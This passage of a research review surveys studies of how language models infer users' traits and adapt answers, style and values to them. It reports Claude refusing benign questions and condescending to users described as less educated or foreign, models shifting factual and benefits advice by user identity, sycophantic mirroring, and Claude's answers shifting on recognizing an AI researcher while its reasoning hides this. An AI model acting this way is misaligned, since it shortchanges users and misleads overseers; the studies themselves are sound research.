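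The two studies are compatible, since Lee and colleagues had up to 100 recent comments from each Reddit user, while Kimi had a single conversation. A chatbot with memory can gather clues over months, so its situation may be closer to the Reddit study's. PRISM's participants were also paid to talk to chatbots, and they may have revealed less than people who paste in their emails and CVs.

### Wrong guesses can still matter

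A model adapts to its own estimate of the user, even if that estimate is wrong. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore compared readings of a model's internal representations with its "revealed beliefs", their term for the assumptions that show in its answers. For example, after a conversation from the PRISM dataset, they asked Llama 3.1 to write a hypothetical Wikipedia infobox or obituary for the user and noted the gender it chose.

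Choi and colleagues trained a second language model, rather than a linear probe, to answer questions about Llama's activations. Its readings matched users' actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked Llama directly. The readings matched the gender in Llama's own answers 73% of the time, so they predicted how Llama would treat a user better than they predicted the user's actual gender. Gender was the only trait the researchers could test this way on real conversations, because their questions about other traits pushed the model toward particular answers. Wording affected the results even for gender. When the researchers asked for a story about the user, the main character was almost always a woman.

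Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, found that probes trained on artificial cues don't transfer well to natural conversations. Probes trained on prompts that began with an explicit cue about the user scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar prompts for all three models tested. On natural conversations they scored only 0.39 to 0.43, while probes trained on such conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72. This is a reason to doubt that the near-perfect accuracies from synthetic tests apply to ordinary chats.

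In these natural conversations, a probe's reading counted as correct if it matched the model's own answer to a multiple-choice question about the user. The 0.70 therefore doesn't conflict with Kimi's poor results, since a probe can read a model's guess correctly even when the guess is wrong. Holmov and colleagues also found that the models' estimates clustered around a default user who was male, European, middle-income and apolitical, though the models' confidence in these traits was limited.

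### From reading a trait to using it

A model may not use all the information that a probe can detect when it writes an answer. After a model processes the words "I'm retired", its activations will carry some trace of them, and a probe may find that trace whether or not it influences a film recommendation. Researchers can get better evidence of influence by changing the activations while keeping the conversation the same. This is the closest they have come to directly setting what Jin and colleagues call the inferred background *B*, which they can't do by rewriting a prompt.

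The usual method is to find a direction *v* in the activations that separates two groups of users, such as richer and poorer ones, and add some multiple of it:

*h′* = *h* + *αv*.

The number *α* sets the strength of the change. In a TalkTuner example, a user from Boston asked how to get to Hawaii for a holiday. When the chatbot's internal estimate of the user's socioeconomic status was set to middle, the chatbot mentioned direct and connecting flights. When the estimate was set to low, the chatbot said there were no direct flights and suggested connections. The question was the same both times, but the answers contradicted each other on whether direct flights existed, so the change affected much more than register or tone.

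Holmov and colleagues tested such edits 4,300 times per model, each time pushing the estimate from one value of a trait to another. Using a direction trained for this purpose, they changed Llama's multiple-choice answers about the user 78% of the time. The same method applied to the raw activations changed them 21% of the time, and a random push of equal size changed them 13% of the time. So activations from which a probe can easily read a trait may still be a poor place to change it. Even the successful edits were imprecise, since answers about the user's other traits changed 37% of the time. The tests measured the model's answers about the user, and for effects on ordinary requests the paper offers only examples, including a changed film recommendation.

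In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) measured how cues about a user's identity affect recommendations. They built pairs of conversations that differed only in whether the user included cues such as a Kwanzaa celebration or youth slang, then asked each of five models to recommend five films. Cues associated with Black users and with children shifted the recommendations in all five models, while cues associated with white users did so in none. In the conditions with strong effects, cues that changed a model's activations more also changed its recommendations more, with correlations of up to 0.87.

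They then removed the direction linked to a trait:

*h′* = *h* − *α*(*v*·*h*)*v*.

An *α* of 1 deletes the direction exactly. In Mistral, removing the gender direction lowered the share of films stereotyped by gender by 17 percentage points, or nearly one film per list of five, and left the share associated with race almost unchanged. Across all 18 combinations of model and trait, the targeted content fell significantly in seven, and the other trait's content stayed the same in only three of those. Some of the largest reductions also required an *α* of 5, which goes far beyond deleting the direction.

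Neplenbroek and colleagues had a similar problem in their template experiments. When users had stated their identity, adding a probe's direction for that identity countered the stereotypes. But when users had stated nothing, adding the "no information" direction generally made the model mention the stereotyped group more often. The probe could identify the "no information" category, but adding its direction evidently didn't stop the model from assuming an identity.

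### Inferring a trait or continuing a topic

These interventions show that something in the activations affects the answer, but it may not be an estimate of who the user is. If a user mentions Kwanzaa and the model then suggests films about Black culture, the model may have inferred the user's race, or it may just have continued the subject. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't tell these explanations apart.

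The strongest evidence for the second explanation comes from the 2026 study by Neplenbroek and colleagues. They added questions about salaries, benefits, medicine, law and politics to the end of real conversations and compared the answers. The recommended salary could differ by as much as $20,000 depending on the conversation. Where demographic groups differed significantly, the gap between the highest and lowest averaged only about $360. The topics of the conversation predicted the advice better than demographics did. Salary recommendations tended to be higher after talk of luxury travel and lower after talk of budgets or job hunting.

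For Gemma 3, they also compared pairs of users. Two people from the same group who had discussed the same topic got salary recommendations that differed by $1,494 on average. The average difference was $1,508 for people from different groups who had discussed the same topic, and $1,678 for people from the same group who had discussed different topics. Topic therefore mattered much more than group, though most of the variation was present even when both were the same.

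The study doesn't rule out inference altogether. Its demographic data didn't include income, and someone planning a luxury holiday is probably better off than someone on a tight budget. A model could be estimating the user's wealth and raising its salary figure to match. Topics also differ between groups, so a chatbot can treat groups differently without inferring who belongs to them. Younger users, for example, talk about job hunting more often, which may help explain why they get slightly lower recommendations.

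Most of this work used open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, because outsiders can't inspect the activations of the leading commercial models. Researchers studying those have to rely on the models' answers and written reasoning. In *User Awareness in Frontier Models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) gave Claude the names, email addresses and occupations of 280 people, some of them well-known AI researchers. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training, Claude's stated confidence that it would act as it had predicted fell by 5 percentage points. The average shift for well-known AI figures was 1.4 points. In the main runs, Claude's written reasoning mentioned recognizing the user in less than 1% of cases, so reading it would have missed nearly all of the effect.

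## Experiments that change who seems to be asking

Researchers can run a counterfactual test without access to a model's activations. They ask the model the same question several times, changing only who appears to be asking, and compare the answers. If the answers differ by more than chance, the user's apparent identity made the difference.

Researchers can state the user's identity in the prompt, for example by opening with "I'm a retired nurse from Leeds", or they can include only cues from which the model may infer it, such as a name, a dialect or an earlier conversation. Stating the identity gives the researcher more control, because the model certainly receives the information. But few people introduce themselves before asking a factual question, and a model may take an introduction as a request to tailor the answer. Cues are closer to ordinary use, but they rarely vary one trait alone.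 A dialect also changes the wording of the question, and an earlier conversation also introduces its own topic.

### Users described as less educated or foreign

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, told the models who was asking by putting a short biography before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions, some about science and some about common misconceptions. One biography described Dr Sharon Williams, a neuroscientist with a Harvard doctorate. In another, Alexei wrote in broken English that he came from a small Russian village without much of a school. On the questions about misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were all significantly less accurate for users described as less educated and for those described as non-native English speakers than with no biography.

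In a cleaner test of education, the researchers wrote pairs of biographies with different schooling but the same hobbies and very similar language. These are the percentages of science questions that each model answered correctly:

| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| American, more educated | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| American, less educated | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
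| Iranian, more educated | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

Claude's accuracy was lower for the less educated user than for the more educated one, by 2.4 points for the American and 25.5 for the Iranian. GPT-4's accuracy barely changed here, though it fell two or three points with another set of less educated biographies. Llama 3 was less accurate with any of the biographies than with none, and did worse for the more educated American than for the less educated one. The extra text itself may have made a small model less accurate. A neutral biography, like the houseplant memory in Hagar's experiment, would have helped separate that effect from the effect of education.

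Refusals explain part of Claude's lost accuracy, because the researchers divided correct answers by all questions asked, including those Claude refused. Across the main experiments, Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% with no biography and 3.0% for less educated Americans. The other two models showed no such increase. When a user whose biography described a Russian villager asked which bombs release much of their energy as heat, Claude said it would rather talk about fishing or folk music. Without a biography, it correctly answered nuclear bombs.

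The researchers also read the refusals and judged 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users to be condescending, patronizing or mocking, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users. Averaging the refusal rates for American and foreign users puts these condescending refusals at about 3% of all Claude's replies to less educated users. Some of the replies quoted as condescending contain a correct answer, such as one telling Alexei that a chart was a bar graph, so a few of these "refusals" may have been answers in the wrong format.

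In several of the quoted replies, Claude spoke as the person in the biography rather than to them. Asked how to beat inflation, it answered in broken English that people "in my village" don't worry about such things. Asked about a type of egg, it wrote as a country boy who knew more about repairing cars. The prompt contained only a biography followed by a question, so Claude may have taken the biography as a character to play. A model playing someone with little schooling would plausibly get science questions wrong. Poole-Dayan and colleagues instead suspect biased training data, and human raters who reward answers that match what they already believe. They acknowledge that their biographies may exaggerate stereotypes and that people seldom use chatbots this way.

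These results are for models from 2024. The team presented the work at a major AI conference in January 2026, but *Study*, an MIT News article, lists the same three models. The 10.9% refusal rate therefore shouldn't be applied to a current version of Claude.

### Dialect and fluency

A user's dialect can reveal something about them even if they don't describe themselves. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) gave two OpenAI models messages that native speakers had written in ten varieties of English. These were standard American English, standard British English and eight others, including African American, Indian, Jamaican, Nigerian and Singaporean English.

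Their first experiment tested whether GPT-3.5 would reply in the same variety of English as the message. For each variety, they chose ten distinctive features of vocabulary and grammar, then counted them in about 50 messages and in the replies. The replies contained 78% as many American features as the messages did, and 72% as many British ones. The figure was 16% for Indian English, 13% for Nigerian, 10% for Kenyan and between 2% and 4% for the other five. When GPT-3.5 kept a feature of these varieties, it was often repeating a word from the message, such as the Kenyan dish *nyama choma*.

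So GPT-3.5 answered nearly everyone in standard English. The 78% isn't evidence that it adapted to Americans, because it would have written that way anyway. It adapted little even to the British. Most of the British features in its replies are also standard in American English, and British spelling appeared in 45% of the messages but only about 5% of the replies.

In the second experiment, native speakers rated replies to messages in their own variety on five-point scales. Speakers of the other varieties rated GPT-3.5's replies as 25% more demeaning, 19% more stereotyping and 15% more condescending than speakers of the two standard varieties did. A 25% increase could be a move from 1.6 to 2. Speakers of the other varieties also rated the replies as 10% more respectful, perhaps because standard English itself seemed respectful to them.

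When GPT-3.5 was asked to match the style of the message, raters found its replies more stereotyping than its ordinary ones and thought they showed less understanding of the message. GPT-4's imitations seemed warmer and showed better understanding than GPT-3.5's, but raters found them 18% more stereotyping. Reactions varied. A Singaporean called the exaggerated local English in one reply "slightly cringeworthy", while a Nigerian was glad that ChatGPT was responding "like people like me". Matching a user's style more closely can evidently count as over-accommodation, even when the model does it more skilfully.

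The Indian and Nigerian messages came from letters, the Singaporean ones from text messages and the American ones from Reddit, and each variety had its own raters. The comparison between varieties was therefore not a strict counterfactual test, and differences in subject matter or in the raters' standards could explain some of the gaps.

Jin and colleagues rewrote the same essay questions in different varieties of English and found no consistent direction in how essay scores differed. The gap between standard and African American English went one way in GPT-4 and Alpaca, and the other way in Llama 2 13B and two sizes of Vicuna, another early open model.

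In the more recent *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) varied the fluency of the prompt without stating anything about the user. They took requests that people had typed to chatbots in Chinese and had a model translate each one into English at several levels of skill. They set content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (such as spelling and punctuation) separately, each on a four-point scale. 34 open models answered 5,000 of the resulting prompts, and an AI judge scored the answers on a five-point scale, using a good translation of the original request as a reference.

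Prompts with weaker organization or vocabulary tended to get replies with the same weaknesses, though the models didn't copy spelling or grammar mistakes. Less fluent prompts also got less useful answers. Each one-point drop in an aspect of fluency was associated with a loss of 0.04 to 0.14 points in answer quality, while a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a gain of about 0.21. A prompt two points worse on the most influential aspect would therefore lower answer quality slightly more than switching to a model a tenth of the size.

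The effects are in the same direction as those Poole-Dayan and colleagues found, but they are much smaller and may have a simpler cause. Content was one of the two aspects that mattered most, and at its lowest level the translating model had instructions to make the ideas vague. A vaguer request will get a vaguer answer whoever sends it, which is adaptation to the message rather than to the user. People who checked 100 of the translations rated them 4.13 out of 5 on average for preserving the original meaning, so some of the request was sometimes lost. A model also wrote all the faulty English, and real learners may make different mistakes.

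### Reading level

Unlike these experiments, *Know Your Audience* (Rooein, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) tested whether chatbots write more simply for a twelve-year-old than for a graduate. The researchers had four models answer science questions for readers of various ages and levels of education, then compared the readability of the answers with the range recommended for each group. They concluded that each model had a fairly fixed range of readability and adapted poorly to different readers, even when the prompt specified them.

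Those models are too old for the result to describe current ones. The test was also easier than a normal chat, because the prompt told the model whom to write for. A sixteen-year-old who mentions her age while asking about rent control gives no such instruction, so a model could pass a test like this and still ignore her age, or simplify its answer when she didn't want it to.

The readability of replies can also change when nobody mentions age or schooling. Of the surface features Zhou and colleagues measured in replies, reading ease changed the most with the prompt's fluency, while the rate of mistakes showed no systematic trend.

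### Tone over a conversation

Tone can shift gradually as a user and a chatbot talk. Xing, Niu and Srivastava (2025) simulated this in *Chameleon LLMs*, with one model playing the user and another the chatbot. The simulated user had one of 100 strong personalities, such as "chronically cynical", and the conversation followed one of 50 scenarios, such as a customer complaining to a company. The chatbot was assigned a helper's role but no personality.

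Before and after the conversation, the chatbot filled in a questionnaire that measures the "Big Five" personality traits, each on a scale from 10 to 50. The researchers then checked whether the change in its scores correlated with the user's scores. They ran 1,000 conversations for each of seven models.

The chatbots generally shifted toward their users' personality traits. The average correlation between a user's trait and the chatbot's shift was 0.38 for agreeableness, 0.34 for conscientiousness and 0.31 for extraversion, and it was weakest for emotional stability. A correlation of 0.38 means that the user's trait accounts for about 14% of the variation in the shift. Chatbots also became more agreeable with users who were less emotionally stable, as a person handling complaints might with an upset customer. This response, which is not imitation, was one of the steadier effects.

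In a separate run of longer conversations with one model, most of the change came within the first few exchanges. In GPT-4o mini, an instruction to imitate the user strengthened the effect, but an instruction to keep the default personality didn't significantly weaken it.

The evidence about tone is indirect, because no person rated the chatbots' replies. The chatbot filled in the second questionnaire with the whole conversation in its context, so its answers may partly reflect the mood of that conversation. The simulated users were also caricatures, so it is unclear how large the change would be with real people.

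Xing and colleagues checked their results against 600 real ChatGPT conversations and again found that users' and chatbots' traits were correlated. The shifts were smaller than in the simulations, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points for agreeableness, compared with 5.6. But these users had never taken a personality test, so GPT-4o mini estimated their traits from the transcripts and filled in the chatbot's questionnaire from the same transcripts. A cheerful conversation could therefore raise both scores even if neither side had influenced the other.

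### Names

A name is a much smaller cue than a biography or a whole conversation. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI compared ChatGPT's answers to real requests when they changed the user's name. The effects were small, with no overall difference in quality between names associated with different genders or races. They judged that fewer than 1% of the differences between answers reflected a harmful stereotype.

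That low percentage counts only harmful stereotypes, so it doesn't show that names leave wording unchanged. Replies can still differ in tone, length or choice of examples. OpenAI was also assessing its own product, though few others could have run the test on such requests.

Differences between the two studies could help explain the contrast with Claude's treatment of Alexei. His biography combined nationality, schooling, hobbies and broken English, while a name alone may give a model little information. The studies also tested different models and counted different outcomes.

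### Earlier conversations and factual answers

The most ambitious test of cues used real conversations. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, took the 8,011 conversations in PRISM, which came from 1,396 people. After each conversation they added a new question, worded identically for everyone. The questions covered medical advice, legal rights, eligibility for US government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries, with 100 or more in each area. One read:

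> I have had a headache for two days.

It went on to ask whether, by professional medical standards, the user should go to the doctor.

The researchers added every question to the end of every conversation, producing more than four million prompts for each of two open models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B. They recorded the figure the model gave for salary questions, and the probability that it would answer "yes" rather than "no" for the others. They counted a question as sensitive to a trait if the answers for two groups differed at p < 0.05 after adjusting for some of the users' other traits.

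In some areas, the answers to more than half the questions depended on whether the user was a woman or a man, or Black or white. Age, religion and region also affected the answers to at least half the questions in some areas. Both models were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for benefits, although the eligibility rules didn't depend on gender. Older users were less likely to be advised to see a doctor about the same symptoms, and more likely to get the answer American conservatives would favour on a political question.

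Testing each question at p < 0.05 would produce about 5 false positives per 100 questions, which can't easily explain counts above 50. But for non-binary users, the models' answers differed on only 10% to 20% of questions, so chance could account for a quarter to half of those differences. The tests also weren't independent, because every question followed the same set of conversations. If the Black participants happened to discuss something that made a model more likely to answer "yes", that could affect its answers to dozens of questions.

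The share of sensitive questions also doesn't measure how much the answers changed. With thousands of conversations, even a slight change in probability can be statistically significant. Kearney and colleagues plot average shifts for gender and ethnicity of roughly 0.1 or less in log odds on yes-or-no questions. A shift of 0.1 would move a probability from 50% to 52.5%. Larger changes on single questions could cancel out in these averages, but most users would probably have got the same yes or no. On the salary questions, the largest average gap was just over $400 a year.

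The answers to the medical and legal questions were also unusually easy to influence. For each symptom, the researchers tried several durations and types of question, and kept the combination for which the model's answer was least certain. They chose the location in each legal question the same way. This is a sensible way to test whether identity can change a close decision, but it makes the results a poor guide to questions with clear answers, such as whether to seek help for sudden chest pain.

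The hardest problem is that people with different identities tend to discuss different topics. Kearney and colleagues adjusted for whether PRISM had asked participants to discuss their values, something controversial or anything they liked, but not for what they actually discussed, and Neplenbroek and colleagues found that topic predicted advice better than identity did in the same collection. The two studies also disagree about age, since Kearney and colleagues found lower salary recommendations for older users and Neplenbroek and colleagues found slightly lower ones for younger users. Some participants may also have stated their identity outright, so the model would not have had to infer it.

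Ethnicity in PRISM is also confounded with geography. The vast majority of its Black participants were from Africa, so a gap between Black and white users could reflect differences in country, concerns or variety of English. It shouldn't be read as a finding about Black Americans.

The paper's title therefore goes further than the evidence. The experiment shows that an earlier conversation can affect the answer to an unrelated factual question, which is worrying whatever the mechanism. But it doesn't show that the effect came from how people talk rather than what they talk about.

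### Political views and false beliefs

Kearney and colleagues restricted the models to one-word answers or a single number, which leaves no room for framing. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, examined full answers from ChatGPT. They created one persona with typically Republican opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, and another with typically Democratic ones, without naming a party. They gave ChatGPT these opinions through either custom instructions or its memory, then asked eight questions on other subjects. They compared the two personas' answers with each other and with those from an account with no stated opinions.

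ChatGPT recommended church programmes, light regulation and secure borders when a user with the Republican custom instructions asked for three ways to improve the world. It recommended universal education, action on climate change, and peace and human rights when the user had the Democratic ones. The user hadn't mentioned religion, borders or the climate, so ChatGPT had apparently inferred a broader political outlook from a few opinions.

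The answers on voter registration differed mainly in framing. All of them supported requiring it, but with custom instructions the Republican version stressed checking eligibility and the Democratic version stressed inclusion. Answers about the effects of climate change and recent scientific news varied little between personas.

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu also compared the answers' wording using Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words that appear in both answers divided by the number that appear in either. The average similarity between the Republican and Democratic answers was 0.24, whether the opinions came from memory or from custom instructions. The average between the two versions of the Republican persona was only 0.23, so by this measure Republican answers resembled each other no more than they resembled Democratic ones.

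Word overlap is a crude measure, and the political pattern in the recommendations looks too consistent to be an accident. But for most questions the researchers collected only one answer per condition, so they can't say how much of any difference was chance. When they asked for news stories on two different days, the same account mostly got different stories.

The stored memories weren't equivalent either. After a discussion of abortion, ChatGPT saved a detailed paragraph about the Democratic persona's views. It repeatedly argued against the Republican persona's views on diversity programmes and vaccination, and saved them only when the researchers told it to.

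A user's stated beliefs can affect accuracy as well as framing. In another experiment, Jin and colleagues began the prompt with a user's true or false belief, such as that the Earth is round or flat, then asked a factual question on another subject, such as whether vaccination causes autism. GPT-4's accuracy was 88.7% after a true belief and about 7 percentage points lower after a false one. Llama 2 70B's was 70.9% after a true belief and 9.5 points lower after a false one.

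Jin and colleagues interpret this as the models creating an echo chamber for the user. But a falsehood in the prompt might make further falsehoods more likely regardless of who believes it. The false statements were also longer, averaging 26 words compared with 15. Attributing the same false belief to the user's neighbour would help to distinguish between these explanations, as the Rolls-Royce comparison did for wealth.

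### From a possible effect to a common one

A well-controlled counterfactual test can prove that a cue changes a model's answers, but not how often this happens to real users, because the researcher decides how often the cue appears. Claude 3 Opus refused about 7 more questions in every 100 when given a biography of a less educated foreign user. If one question in a thousand came with such a description, that would add only about 7 refusals per 100,000 questions. But if a chatbot stored the description in its memory and used it in every conversation, that user would always face the higher refusal rate.

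The cues in experiments also differ from those in ordinary use. Audits of people's own accounts have found that stated identities exaggerate the differences between real users, and caricatures like Alexei probably exaggerate them further. Other experiments may miss part of the effect. Kearney and colleagues gave every user the same final question, which removed the cue the model would have had from each user's own phrasing. Some tests of sycophancy come closer to ordinary use by drawing on real users' histories.

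## Style matching in real conversation transcripts

Transcripts of real conversations show what happens when people write whatever they like, but the subject and task vary along with the user's style. Any of the three may be why a reply resembles a user's message.

Much of this research uses WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. The users agreed to share their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT through a website run by the Allen Institute for AI. ChatGPT probably had no access to their earlier chats, so it could adapt only to what they wrote in the current one.

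### ChatGPT and its users in eight languages

Blevins sampled up to 5,000 WildChat conversations in each of eight languages: English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Russian, Turkish and Chinese. Each conversation had two to ten exchanges with GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4. Blevins applied the convergence formula to function words and to each language's 100 most frequent nouns. The formula measures how much more likely a reply is to contain a feature when the previous turn contains it.

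The English comparison used two collections of human conversations: everyday dialogues written by language learners and technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system.

| Who is matching whom | Function words, average | Negations only | Nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT matching its users | 0.068 | 0.213 | 0.442 |
| Users matching ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.081 | 0.141 |
| People in everyday dialogues | 0.036 | −0.005 | 0.132 |
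| Ubuntu users asking for help | 0.022 | 0.012 | 0.104 |
| Ubuntu users giving help | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.103 |

When a user's message contained a commonly used noun, ChatGPT's reply was on average 44 percentage points more likely than usual to also contain it. Users repeated ChatGPT's nouns about a third as much. ChatGPT also matched users' function words about twice as much as they matched ChatGPT's, though the gap ranged from 22% for prepositions to 164% for negations such as "not" and "never".

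In all eight languages, ChatGPT matched its users more than they matched it. Its average score for function words ranged from 0.048 in Portuguese to 0.135 in Italian. The Italian score is hard to compare with the others because the Italian dictionary covered only five of the nine families of function words, and one of those five, quantifiers, had an unusually high score of 0.337.

The users matched ChatGPT's function words about as much as people matched each other in the everyday dialogues, and more than the Ubuntu users did. The exception was negations, on which neither human collection showed significant matching. Blevins suggests that this kind of matching is largely unconscious and happens with any partner who writes fluently enough. Earlier research had found that people adapt to chatbots differently than to other people, but those chatbots often gave incoherent replies. The human comparison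 covers only English, so it is unclear whether the same is true of the other seven languages.

### How long replies affect the comparison

Length could explain part of ChatGPT's high noun score, because ChatGPT writes much more than people do in chats. By Blevins's counts, the average English WildChat conversation contained about 2,560 words and punctuation marks, compared with 240 for the average Ubuntu conversation, although both averaged six turns. A long answer about deleting a file is much more likely to include the word "file" than a short reply such as "try sudo rm".

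For common function words, length can have the opposite effect, because nearly every long reply contains them. This may be why ChatGPT's score was only 0.022 for prepositions but 0.213 for negations, which a long reply is more likely to lack. But longer messages also tend to get longer replies, which can create apparent matching, as Gao and colleagues showed with court hearings. The formula doesn't correct for any of these effects, so the scores are better evidence that ChatGPT follows its users' wording than of how far it exceeds people in doing so.

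The gap in noun repetition could also come from the two sides' roles, since users choose the subject and ChatGPT answers. The Ubuntu chats are some evidence against this, because the people giving help repeated nouns no more than the people asking for it, although the helpers also wrote short replies.

### Models that take over a person's turns

In their earlier study, Blevins and colleagues had models take over one speaker's turns in existing dialogues. They avoided much of the length problem by limiting each reply to 40 tokens, or roughly 30 words. The dialogues came from everyday conversations, radio interviews and film scripts, and the models always received at least the first five turns.

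The sixteen models were Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3, each in four sizes. Each size came in a pretrained version, which had learned only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, which had been trained further to act as an assistant. Across all models and collections, replies matched the previous turn's function words significantly better than random turns did in 44 of 48 cases. Results were less consistent when replies were compared with what the original speakers had said at the same points. Models reused significantly more of the previous turn's words than people did in 79% of cases, and matched its length more closely in 63%. They matched individual families of function words more closely than people did in 10% to 56% of cases, depending on the family.

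Most of this excess matching came from the pretrained models. In the everyday dialogues, the instruction-tuned Llama models matched most families of function words about as much as people did, and the instruction-tuned Gemma models often matched them less. Larger models tended to match length, function words and names slightly less than smaller ones, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

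In WildChat, ChatGPT scored about twice as high as its users on matching function words, although these results suggest that an instruction-tuned model would match them about as much as people do. Differences in the studies' models, conversations or measures could explain the discrepancy. The earlier study measured style matching, which also rises when both speakers leave a feature out. For example, the largest pretrained Llama model seemed to match people's quantifiers unusually well. But it used them less than people did, and at similar rates whether or not the previous turn contained one (28.6% and 24.1%). Blevins and colleagues think this general underuse explains at least part of the apparent matching, since most turns contained no quantifier.

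The models also resembled the speaker they were replacing more than the speaker they were answering, just as people sound more like themselves than like the person they are talking to. The models in this experiment were therefore continuing one person's style as well as responding to another's, whereas a chatbot talking to a real user has no earlier human turns of its own to imitate.

### Whether matching grows during a conversation

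If a chatbot gradually learns a user's style, its matching should increase from turn to turn. Blevins tested for this in 32 cases, covering both speakers, both kinds of words and all eight languages. Ten cases showed a significant trend, four upward and six downward, when chance would produce only one or two. In Russian, both speakers matched each other's function words more as the conversation went on, while in Portuguese both did so less. The steepest change was in Chinese, where ChatGPT's noun score fell by about 0.05 per turn.

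Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026), in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, reached a different conclusion about users. They studied 1,319 English conversations from a later release of WildChat, all with the newer GPT-4o. For each turn, they calculated how often ten kinds of function words appeared and compared the rates with those in the other side's previous turn. They repeated the comparison with a random turn from another conversation. The difference between the two similarities shows how much more closely a speaker matched their own partner than someone in an unrelated conversation.

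GPT-4o adapted most in its first reply, where the difference was 0.171. Over the next ten replies, the difference averaged 0.068 with no significant trend. For users, it averaged 0.037 and grew by about 0.004 per turn. This growth came only from first-person singular pronouns such as "I" and second-person pronouns such as "you". These numbers happen to resemble Blevins's but are on a different scale.

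The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. Suppose a chatbot uses "I" and "me" for 2% of its words throughout a conversation. The user's first four messages are each 50 words long and contain five, four, three and two of these words. The user's rate falls from 10% to 4%, and similarity on this category, which Chen and colleagues calculate as 1 minus the difference in rates, rises from 0.92 to 0.98. But every user message contains at least one of these words, whatever the chatbot has just written, so the user's convergence by Blevins's formula is 1 − 1 = 0 throughout.

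Blevins also points out that a tendency to follow the other speaker can bring two styles together over time, even if the tendency stays constant. Blevins's tests for trends averaged across all the families of function words, so they could easily miss a change in a few pronouns.

Chen and colleagues found only a small increase in similarity. Similarity rose in 50.2% of conversations, and the trend was no longer significant when they left out the first of the ten turns. The increase appeared mainly in a mixed group of conversations that included translation, role-play and casual chat, and was absent from conversations about coding.

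Some of the change in pronouns may happen in any conversation, rather than in response to GPT-4o's style, since people in recorded telephone calls also said "I" less as they went on. That alone shouldn't make users' style more similar to their own chatbot's turns than to random chatbot turns. But the random turns came from conversations on any subject, so a user and a chatbot who settled into a role-play could both start saying "you" more often without either copying the other.

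Some chatbots and users may not converge in style at all. *Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, a 2026 conference abstract about 148,484 conversations from mainland China and Hong Kong, reports that meaning converged in about 77% of cases while linguistic style diverged in about 57%. The abstract doesn't explain how the researchers measured either one. Blevins's Chinese results show a similar but weaker pattern. ChatGPT's noun score was higher in Chinese than in any other language, at 0.590, but its function-word score was the second lowest.

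### Partisan wording

Choosing between "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker" can suggest a political view. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) compiled 60 pairs of terms like these and looked for them in 7,674 political conversations from WildChat. They scored the user's and the chatbot's wording from −1 (all liberal terms) to +1 (all conservative terms), and excluded conversations in which the user had asked for a particular political perspective.

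ChatGPT's wording tended to follow the user's. Users who used only conservative terms got replies that scored about 0.32 higher than replies to users whose terms were evenly balanced. This difference hardly changed when the researchers controlled for broad topic, country and model. They found no conversation in which a user wrote mainly in liberal terms and ChatGPT answered mainly in conservative ones, and only a handful in which the reverse happened.

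Bisbee and colleagues also compared different conversations by the same person. Many repeat users switched between conservative and liberal wording from one chat to the next, and ChatGPT's wording changed with them. The association was stronger here, at 0.42, so stable differences between users can't explain it. ChatGPT could have inferred a different political identity each time, since it probably had no information linking the chats to the same person. A simpler explanation is that it reused the user's terms.

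The terms in some pairs also refer to different things. "Estate tax" and "death tax" are two names for one tax, but "voter fraud" and "voter suppression" are different alleged problems. A user who asks about fraud will get an answer about fraud, and controlling for the topic of elections doesn't remove that difference. The score doesn't measure stance either. A reply that there is no evidence of widespread voter fraud would count as conservative wording, even though it rejects a claim made mostly by conservatives.

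### Values and tone

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, examined the values that users and Claude expressed rather than their individual words. It covered 308,210 conversations from one week in February 2025, after excluding those that called mainly for facts. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude identify each side's values, such as authenticity or efficiency, and classify how Claude had responded to the user's.

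Claude strongly supported the user's values in 28.2% of these conversations and mildly supported them in 14.5%. It reframed them in 6.6%, acknowledging the user's concern but suggesting another way of looking at it, and resisted them in 5.4%. Users expressed no clear values in about a third of the conversations. In the rest, Claude was supportive about two-thirds of the time and resisted about one time in twelve.

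Huang and colleagues call it mirroring when Claude expresses the same value as the user. Among conversations in which the user had expressed a value, this happened in 20.1% of supportive ones, 15.3% of those with reframing and 1.2% of those with strong resistance. These percentages include overlap that would occur by chance. Claude expressed professionalism in 22.9% of all the conversations, for example, so it would often share that value with a user even if the user's values had no effect on its replies. Separate tests did show that Claude expressed many values, including authenticity, more often when the user had expressed them.

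Mirroring a value can also be part of doing what the user asked. Users expressed authenticity as a value most often when they wanted help with marketing, fiction or job applications. Someone who asks for a cover letter that sounds authentic should get one, and writing it reveals little about whether Claude would endorse their opinions. In *Values in the wild*, its summary of the research, Anthropic wrote that some mirroring is appropriate and some is "pure sycophancy", and that the results don't show which is which.

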